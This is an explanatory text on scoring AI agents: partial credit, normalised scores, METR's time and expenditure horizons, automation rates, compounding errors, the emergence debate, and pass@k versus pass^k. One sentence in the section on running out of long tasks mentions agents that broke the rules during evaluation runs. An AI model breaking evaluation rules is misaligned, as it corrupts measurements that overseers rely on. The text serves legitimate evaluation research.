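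The method detects changes that pass/fail scoring misses. Qin and colleagues compared agents' runs with and without written instructions for a procedure. Among the 879 pairs in which the agent failed both times, the instructions raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. However, the method can't recover information that the log doesn't contain. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the grader abstained on 42.1% of the items. In 58 of the 74 pairs it could compare, the successful and unsuccessful runs had identical scores.

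### Conditions that were already true

An agent can also get credit for things it didn't do. The tasks in ClawForge start partly finished, because Lai and colleagues want to know whether agents look at the existing work before adding to it. In one task, the user is preparing a software release in Berlin. The next step is already on the task board, and the agent must write a handoff file and add a missing meeting to the calendar. Four of the checks are:

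- The existing item is still on the board.
- The board has no duplicate of it.
- The handoff file exists.
- The meeting is on the calendar.

The first two checks pass before the agent does anything. If these four checks were the only ones and had equal weight, an idle agent would score 0.5. An agent that wrote the file and added the meeting but also created a duplicate would score 0.75, only 0.25 more than the idle one.

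The designer can correct for this by measuring the improvement over the starting state:

Adjusted score = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The idle agent then gets 0, and an agent that only writes the file gets (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. An agent that only deletes the board item gets −0.5. Another solution is to make the first two checks mandatory and give no points for them. That suits conditions the agent only has to leave alone, although a single duplicate would then cancel the credit for all the useful work.

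Lists of forbidden actions have the same weakness. An agent that does nothing avoids every forbidden action, so if each one avoided earns a point, an empty answer can earn many. MA-Bench includes such negative items, and its designers had to correct thirteen of them because the polarity was wrong. As with τ-bench, grading an idle agent reveals these unearned points. Qin and colleagues graded four runs in which the agent had done no substantial work, and all four scored 0.

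### Steps that the agent later undoes

A grader can check whether the agent ever reached a milestone or whether the result still holds at the end. DeepRed's graders read the log, so a milestone counts once the agent reaches it. This is reasonable for a hacking exercise, where an agent that has learned a password still knows it later, but less so for accounts. Suppose the invoice agent deleted two of its correct entries and their files while tidying up. Ignoring any effect on the report, its score would still be 29/36 (0.81) based on milestones reached, but 23/36 (0.64) based on the final state. The second score better describes what the company received.

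The final state isn't always enough to score a task either. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 30 simulated robot tasks, and the scoring rule for each depends on whether the task allows repairs. In one task, the robot carries loose balls on a tray and must keep each ball inside a marked circle. If a ball leaves its circle, the attempt fails even if the ball rolls back. In another, the robot erases unwanted lines from a whiteboard, and if it accidentally erases part of the original drawing, it can redraw that part without failing. Repeating an action earns more credit only if it meets a new requirement, so a robot can't collect points by repeating an easy step.

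Results can also stop being true through no fault of the agent. Huang, Wang and colleagues saved a set of EverydayBench answers and graded them several times against the live web. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30, because changes to the web removed support for some of the claims. Comparing two agents fairly therefore requires grading them at about the same time.

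### Scores that shouldn't share an average

Partial scores on different tasks may not measure the same thing. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested models on twelve kinds of reasoning problem in which new arguments can overturn earlier conclusions. In some, the model reports which claims hold, and in others it changes the set of arguments to produce a particular result. Each kind has its own partial score, which may reflect how much of an answer the model recovered or how small its changes were. Deveci and colleagues therefore compare partial scores only within one kind of problem. For overall results, they use the share of problems a model solved completely, which means the same thing for every kind.

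The partial scores are still informative within each kind of problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a partial score of 93.6 out of 100 on identifying why a claim failed, but solved only 57.5% of those problems completely. When Qwen3.5-27B had to report the status of several claims at once, its partial score fell from 95.1 on the simplest third of the levels to 84.5 on the most complex third, while its share of complete solutions fell from 72.5% to 10.0%.

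Some fall like this is expected, because small risks of error compound when an answer has many parts. But Deveci and colleagues found that models usually solved more problems completely than they would have if errors were independent. The errors were concentrated in particular problems, so multiplying small risks does not fully explain the low rates of complete success.

Huang, Wu and colleagues average partial scores across their robot tasks, although they say the rules for partial credit differ from task to task. They divide the tasks into three equal groups, which test memory, physical skill and the two combined. The combined tasks count for half of the overall partial score but a third of the overall success rate. GPT-6 Astra did worst on the combined tasks, so its overall partial score (30.2 out of 100) was lower than its overall success rate (34.6%). This is possible only because the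 two averages use different weights. Within any one task, the average partial score can't be lower than the success rate, because every success earns the full 100 points.

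## How far is a result from the best possible one, or from a human's?

A checklist works when a job has parts that an agent either completes or doesn't. Profit, speed and game scores have no such parts. To judge whether a score of, say, 900 points is good, evaluators have to compare it with another score, usually the best possible one, one from acting at random or one that a person can reach.

### Regret, normalised scores and the optimality gap

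An agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable one. If the best price for a product would earn a shop €1,000 a day and the agent's price earns €900, the agent's regret is €100 a day. When an agent learns as it goes, researchers often add up the regret over all its attempts. Ten days at €900 followed by twenty at €1,000 give a cumulative regret of €1,000, all from the first ten days.

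Regret is easy to interpret because it keeps the original units, but this makes it hard to compare across tasks. A loss of €100 is small if random prices would earn nothing and large if they would earn €850. The normalised score takes the random result into account:

Normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (reference score − random score)

With the best price as the reference, the agent scores 900/1,000 = 0.9 in the first case and 50/150 = 0.33 in the second. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random, and 1 means it matched the reference. The goal-directedness formula from the block experiments uses the same scale, but its reference was the system's own estimated capability.

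The optimality gap is usually the fraction of the best possible score that the agent missed, so an agent that scores 90 out of a possible 100 has a gap of 10%. In reinforcement learning, the term can also mean the average shortfall below a normalised score of 1, where a score above 1 counts as no shortfall. Suppose an agent's normalised scores on three games are 0.2, 0.4 and 12. The mean is 4.2, although the agent is far behind the reference on two of the games. The optimality gap is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.47, because the third score can't make up for the other two.

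All of these measures depend on the reference. Suppose an agent earns 900 points in a game where random play earns 100:

| Reference | Reference score | Agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Average player | 500 | 2.00 |
| Expert | 1,700 | 0.50 |
| World record | 4,100 | 0.20 |
| Theoretical maximum | 16,100 | 0.05 |

The agent is twice as good as a person or one-twentieth as good as possible, and both descriptions are correct.

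### When nobody knows the best result

For many tasks, the best possible result is unknown, but a designer can sometimes calculate a limit on how good it could be. Suppose an agent plans a delivery route of 110 km, and the shortest route would be 100 km if delivery times didn't matter. The best route that meets the delivery times can't be shorter than 100 km, so the agent's route is at most 10% longer than the best one.

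Otherwise the usual reference is the best result so far, which can change quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, over 77 records. The twelfth record, about five minutes, had no gap to the best result when it was set, but it is three and a half times as long as the March 2026 record. A reported gap therefore needs a date, and publishing the raw score as well lets others recalculate the gap later.

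### Scores that depend on spending

Using a human as the reference is also complicated because people, like many agents, do better when they have more time. In July 2026, METR published a framework that treats the score as a function of expenditure, written s_A(x) for the agent and s_H(x) for a human. Expenditure x can be money, time or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes), but comparing an agent with a person requires a common unit.

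Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and each percentage point of improvement scores one point. An engineer costs $100 an hour and gains one point an hour, so the human curve is a straight line. The agent gains four points for every $100 until it has spent $500, and after that only one point for every $400. Its curve climbs steeply, bends and flattens out:

| Spending | Engineer's score | Agent's score |
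|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5 | 20 |
| $900 | 9 | 21 |
| $2,500 | 25 | 25 |
| $4,500 | 45 | 30 |

The most common measure is the score at a fixed budget. At $900 the agent leads 21 to 9, but at $4,500 it trails 30 to 45. Comparing scores at a single budget is enough only if they have stopped rising by that point.

The *expenditure at fixed score* instead compares how much each must spend to reach the same score. The agent needs $500 to reach 20 points, a quarter of the engineer's $2,000. To reach 30 points, the agent needs $4,500 and the engineer needs $3,000.

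A *binary time horizon* is based on whether the agent matches the score that a person reaches in a given time. With a $900 budget, the agent matches the eight-hour score (8 points) and the 20-hour score (20 points) but not the 40-hour score (40 points). A single task gives only these passes and failures, and METR combines results from many tasks to estimate a horizon.

The *continuous time horizon* is the time a person would need to reach the agent's actual score. The agent's 21 points at $900 correspond to 21 hours of the engineer's work. Another agent that scored 39 points would have the same three binary results but a continuous horizon of 39 hours. Turning the score into a pass discards this difference, so researchers need more tests to detect that one agent is better than another. But a binary reference requires them to measure only one point on the human curve, and it also suits tasks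 that can only be passed or failed.

Finally, the *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Here it is $2,500, where the curves cross. The best plan, though, is to spend only $500 on the agent and then switch to the engineer, who gains further points more cheaply. The agent's 20 points would have cost $2,000 in engineering time, so this plan saves $1,500.

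### The NanoGPT experiment

In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) tried the last of these measures on the NanoGPT speedrun. The hard part was estimating the human curve. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours in total and improved the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. Its estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. This gave around 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

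Six models then worked as agents to improve on the 78th record, a training run of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and in most runs 70–90% of the cost was computing for experiments. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will appear to make progress even if none is really faster. When METR reran the claimed improvements at least 40 times each, those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of between $600 and $3,300.

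The two strongest were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes in the first row. METR considers the method useful for comparing models despite this uncertainty, but the dollar figures are rough. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that produced about 60% of Opus's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the other changes were fitted too closely to the exact target.

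METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun, so a horizon of $3,300 is small. METR concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to progress on this problem. The experiment did not measure how much agents help people who use them as assistants, and it included no model newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their successors may well have longer horizons. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 achieves similar performance in 26% fewer steps on average.

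### Fitting the 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced to express an agent's ability in human terms. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it:

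1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. A logistic regression finds the curve that best predicts the agent's success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

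If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the curve is

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The predicted success rate is 73% on two-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 27% on eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of about an hour and a half.

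The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent completes half of each task, or that it has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

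METR converts the continuous scores of some of the tasks to pass or fail, and acknowledges in its expenditure study that this discards information.

The human times are another weakness. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that they average only successful attempts and ignore the people who failed. Including those people raises the horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks are harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time (how long the longest horizons take to double) changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

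A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

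### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, researchers need tasks that the agent sometimes fails, and strong agents fail few of the available tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models in 2025. The shortage was severe by early 2026; *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

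The UK AI Security Institute dealt with a similar problem by capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The cap makes it possible to compare models again, but the resulting horizon describes performance under that token limit.

METR has since added longer tasks and published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the exact length is less certain than the fact that it is growing quickly. Runs in which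 an agent broke the rules can also distort a horizon, depending on how the evaluators count them.

A horizon from one set of tasks may not apply to others. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic checks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated horizons for real tasks from internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, they were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend gave roughly 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. These are one person's calculations from two companies' data, but OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones.

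### Comparing finished work

Researchers can also compare an agent's finished work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time achieved 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

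The automation rate is another pass/fail score, so it can't show which agents are improving when almost all of them fail almost every project. The index therefore also has a relative score, which comes from comparing agents' work in pairs. It uses the Elo system, originally a way to rate chess players. If one agent's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

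An agent with a 200-point lead over another wins about 76% of comparisons between them. Both agents might still have an automation rate near zero, since the better of two pieces of work can be unusable.

OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on professional work in many occupations, also compares work in pairs, but one piece in each pair comes from a person. Experts in the occupation choose the better piece or declare a tie, without knowing which is the model's. If a model wins 30 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50, its win rate is 30%, and its work is at least as good as the person's in 50% of cases.

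A second professional exactly as good as the first would also lose some comparisons, so neither 50% nor 41.3% is a fraction of human ability. If 20% of comparisons were ties, the two professionals would split the other 80% equally, and the second would be at least as good as the first in 60% of all comparisons. A score well below 100% can therefore mean parity with people on this kind of measure.

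GDPval also estimates whether using the model saves time. As METR describes the method, an expert reviews the model's one attempt and, if it isn't good enough, a person does the work. If the model takes M hours, the review R hours and the person H hours, and the model's win rate is w, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

Suppose the job takes a person seven hours, the model six minutes and the review an hour and a half. With a win rate of 50%, the expected time is 0.1 + 1.5 + 3.5 = 5.1 hours, which saves 1.9 hours. With a win rate of 20%, the expected time rises to 7.2 hours, so using the model wastes time. The formula adds the full seven hours for every failed attempt, even if the model's work needs only a small correction, so it can underestimate the value of partly successful work.

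The required standard also makes a large difference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Faisal describes one of METR's new tasks, in which models designed evaluations for METR's research. None of the evaluations was good enough to use, but METR's staff rated Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, they had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

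### After systems overtake people

Human references become less informative as systems pass them. If an agent beats the eight-hour, 20-hour and 40-hour references on every task, its binary results are all passes and can't show further improvement. A continuous time horizon can still show improvement after that, but it is undefined once the agent scores higher than any person could with any amount of time. A win rate against professionals can't show improvement once it reaches 100%.

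The expenditure horizon fails differently, because it has no finite value when an agent beats people at every budget. Suppose a new agent in the earlier example keeps gaining four points for every $100. Its curve is always above the engineer's, so the two never cross. The relative cost of reaching a fixed score still works as a measure. The agent reaches 20 points for $500, compared with the engineer's $2,000, and 40 points for $1,000, compared with $4,000, so it costs a quarter as much at either score. METR identifies this as the one measure of its kind that remains useful in such cases, although it still requires a score that people can reach.

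Even without a human reference, a score with a fixed maximum can leave no room to show further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and 100% on ExploitBench. Where the score is a probability of success p, METR suggests using −log₁₀(1 − p), often called the number of nines. It is 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%, so each tenfold cut in failures adds 1. At 100% it is infinite, which in practice means the test was too short or too easy to produce a failure.

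Tasks without a maximum, such as the speedrun, can keep measuring progress for much longer. METR already describes people's performance by what a further improvement costs, and it proposes doing the same for agents once they outperform people at every budget. If an agent could make NanoGPT training 1% faster for $500, anyone could compare that with the $2,500 it costs people, and later with the cost of the same improvement using a newer agent.

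## What do pass rates and average scores each hide?

Researchers usually summarise results like those above as a pass rate or an average score. Two agents can have the same pass rate even if one nearly finishes every job it fails and the other barely starts the ones it fails. They can also have the same average score even if one completes far more jobs than the other.

### How small errors compound

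Suppose an agent gets each of a job's k parts right with probability s, independently of the others. It completes the whole job with probability sᵏ, but its mean partial score is s regardless of the number of parts.

| Mean partial score (s) | Full-pass rate, 20 parts | Full-pass rate, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

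Raising s, the success rate on each part, from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 to the partial score, but it raises the full-pass rate on a 20-part job from 12% to 82%. Someone who sees only the 12% might conclude that the agent can't do the work, although it gets nine parts in ten right.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the pass rate falls to a chosen level r:

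H = ln r / ln s

For a pass rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps when s is 0.99, 138 when s is 0.995 and 693 when s is 0.999. When s is close to 1, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job the agent can finish at that pass rate. Progress can therefore look slow on a test of single steps while time horizons grow quickly.

The formula assumes that s stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word and added its number to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through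 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the conversation. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, so earlier errors make later ones more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost little accuracy because of length, but they still lost accuracy because of their own errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer also avoided the loss from errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

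When one mistake leads to others, partial scores should fall more than pass rates. If a single mistake is enough to fail the run, the later mistakes lower only the partial score. In tasks where the agent could have gone back and corrected the first mistake, the later ones can also prevent a pass.

In another test, the researchers measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Among models from 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, these lengths would correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. Distinguishing GPT-5 from Claude 4 Sonnet by their accuracy on single steps would take more than ten thousand questions.

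Errors can also cluster in particular jobs, as Deveci and colleagues found with reasoning problems, and this raises the pass rate for a given average score. Suppose an agent gets every part right in half of its 20-part jobs and has an independent 90% chance of getting each part right in the rest. Its mean partial score is 0.95, and it fully passes 56% of the jobs, compared with the 36% given by the simple formula.

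### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Compounding is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. If they do, dangerous abilities might appear without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

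Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose the correct answer is five tokens long, and each larger model is 20 percentage points more likely to get each token right:

| Probability of getting a token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
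| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

As models improve, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of exact answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the jump because a low success rate can show up as zero. On 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of getting none right.

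Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two arithmetic tasks by rescoring the same answers from GPT-3 models. As the models got larger, exact-match scores jumped on answers of four or five digits, while token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact matching.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact matching or a metric that gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. This doesn't show that every jump would vanish under another metric, which the researchers could check directly only for LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error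 of the model's probabilities.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On three tasks that required a written answer, they found the jump under every metric BIG-Bench provided, including several that give credit for partly matching text. But a partial-credit metric can also be nonlinear, which weakens this evidence. Wei and colleagues' other check gives Schaeffer and colleagues some support, because on six tasks, small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as they grew, even while their scores were near chance.

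Du, Zeng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some thresholds are real in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size.

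The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct option on the two exam tests. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only toward the level of blind guessing. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that is confident and wrong gets a worse Brier score, up to 2. It can approach 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers, so a smooth improvement in the score does not always mean progress on the task. This might also apply to the LaMDA result. After the threshold, though, accuracy climbed gradually, which is evidence that learning started suddenly but did not produce competence all at once. The thresholds are comparable only between models trained on the same data with the same tokens.

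Individual training runs can also show sudden jumps in performance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of successful runs and one of failures. The clusters were still there when the researchers used a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

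No run succeeded below a minimum size. Above it, the share of successful runs grew gradually with size, so a developer who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump, with the size at which it appeared depending on luck. The average score over all the seeds rose more smoothly, but it could lie between the clusters of scores, where there were few models.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its upper layer 80 times and trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored around or above chance. The failing copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the clusters reflect format more than knowledge. Resetting part of a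 trained model also only approximates training a large model from scratch many times.

Both sides are partly right. Many jumps in scores come from the metric, and a score of zero on an all-or-nothing test doesn't show that models have stopped improving. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) reports this pattern in recent models that had to fill in several fields correctly. The exact score stayed near zero until one system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. In the paper's theory, if the error on each field shrinks in proportion to 1/(scale)^α, requiring k correct fields multiplies the necessary scale by k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, four fields require 16 times the scale of one.

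*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps, while others persist as clusters across seeds and as reorganisations inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Nobody can reliably predict where the remaining jumps will occur.

### How many full passes can an average contain?

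An average partial score has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how many runs were complete. Let M be the mean partial score, f the full-pass rate and u the average score of the incomplete runs. Then

M = f + (1 − f)u, so f = (M − u)/(1 − u)

If no incomplete run can score more than c, then u lies between 0 and c. For any M of at least c, the full-pass rate must therefore satisfy

(M − c)/(1 − c) ≤ f ≤ M

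One of the programming tasks that Khanal and colleagues use has four subtasks with weights of 0.25, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20. An agent that misses only one of the smallest subtasks scores 0.80, so c is 0.80. A mean of 0.86 then fits any full-pass rate from 30% to 86%:

| Full-pass rate | Average score of incomplete runs | Mean partial score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 86% | 0 | 0.86 |

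Dividing the work into more checks widens the range. With 36 equally weighted checks, an incomplete run of the invoice job can score 35/36, or 0.97, so a mean of 0.86 is possible even if the agent never finishes a job.

In Khanal and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 3.2 both had a mean partial score of 0.67 on tasks that take people 5 to 30 minutes. Qwen fully passed 62% of its runs and Mistral 53%. By the formula above, Qwen's incomplete runs averaged 0.13 and Mistral's 0.30. The margins of error on the pass rates are about 10 percentage points, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

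### One success or success every time

A pass rate is also an average over repeated attempts, and two measures separate what it combines. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

At p = 80%, five attempts give a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%. pass@k is appropriate when someone can easily check the results and keep a good one, for example by running a program's tests. pass^k is a better guide when every attempt affects someone, as in customer service.

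These formulas apply to one task at a time. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the others, while an erratic agent has a 50% chance on every task:

| Agent | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Extra attempts help only the erratic agent. The steady agent needs a new ability before it can solve more tasks, but a user can learn which tasks to trust it with. Researchers have to calculate either measure for each task and then average the results across the benchmark, because applying the formula to the overall pass rate would give the erratic agent's numbers for both agents.

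An older result on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, shows how large the error can be. Khanal and colleagues report that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. (They print the 25% as pass@8, but their description matches pass^8.) If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time. It must have solved some tasks almost every time and others much less often.

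Attempts at the same task can also be too similar to count as separate chances. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, tested a robot policy that succeeded 54.9% of the time on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. Eight independent attempts with that success rate would include at least one success 99.8% of the time. The actual figure was 57.6%, because the eight candidate actions were nearly identical. Reaching even 57.6% requires a perfect judge that tries all eight and picks the best. With a real automatic judge, the policy succeeded 55.5% of the time.

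Estimates from a few runs need one more correction. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, putting p = 0.8 into the formula gives a pass^5 of 33%. But of the 252 ways to choose five of those ten runs, only 56 contain five successes, which gives 22%. In general, for c successes in n runs,

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. These estimates are correct on average. Raising the observed success rate to a power gives a pass^k that is too high on average, because lucky samples push it up more than unlucky ones pull it down.

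### Reliability on longer jobs

Khanal and colleagues' reliability study, from early 2026, compares pass rates and partial scores as jobs get longer. It has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths. Ten models with downloadable parameters attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. These are the averages for the simpler harness:

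| Human working time | Success on one attempt | Partial score, all tasks | Partial score, software | Partial score, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The overall averages don't show a large difference between software and document tasks. Partial scores halved on software tasks but hardly changed on document tasks. This is partly because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, whereas a software task of that length needs 15 to 25.

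Success on short tasks was also a poor guide to success on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks, 74.7% and 75.8%, but 54.5% and 34.3% on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth. The other harness let the models keep notes that they saw at every turn, but it didn't raise any model's partial score on the longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's by 0.14.

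Two of the study's conclusions are less well supported than these results. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. They treat a 30–120 minute task as equivalent to four short ones, so they predict a success rate equal to the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than this. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, had a success rate of 62.6%, compared with a predicted 30%.

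They also found that the variance in success between tasks grew with length for the strongest models and shrank for the weakest, and they interpret a large increase as a sign of capability. Much of this pattern follows from the formula for the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), which is highest when the success rate p is 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.2, and the measured factor was 2.5.

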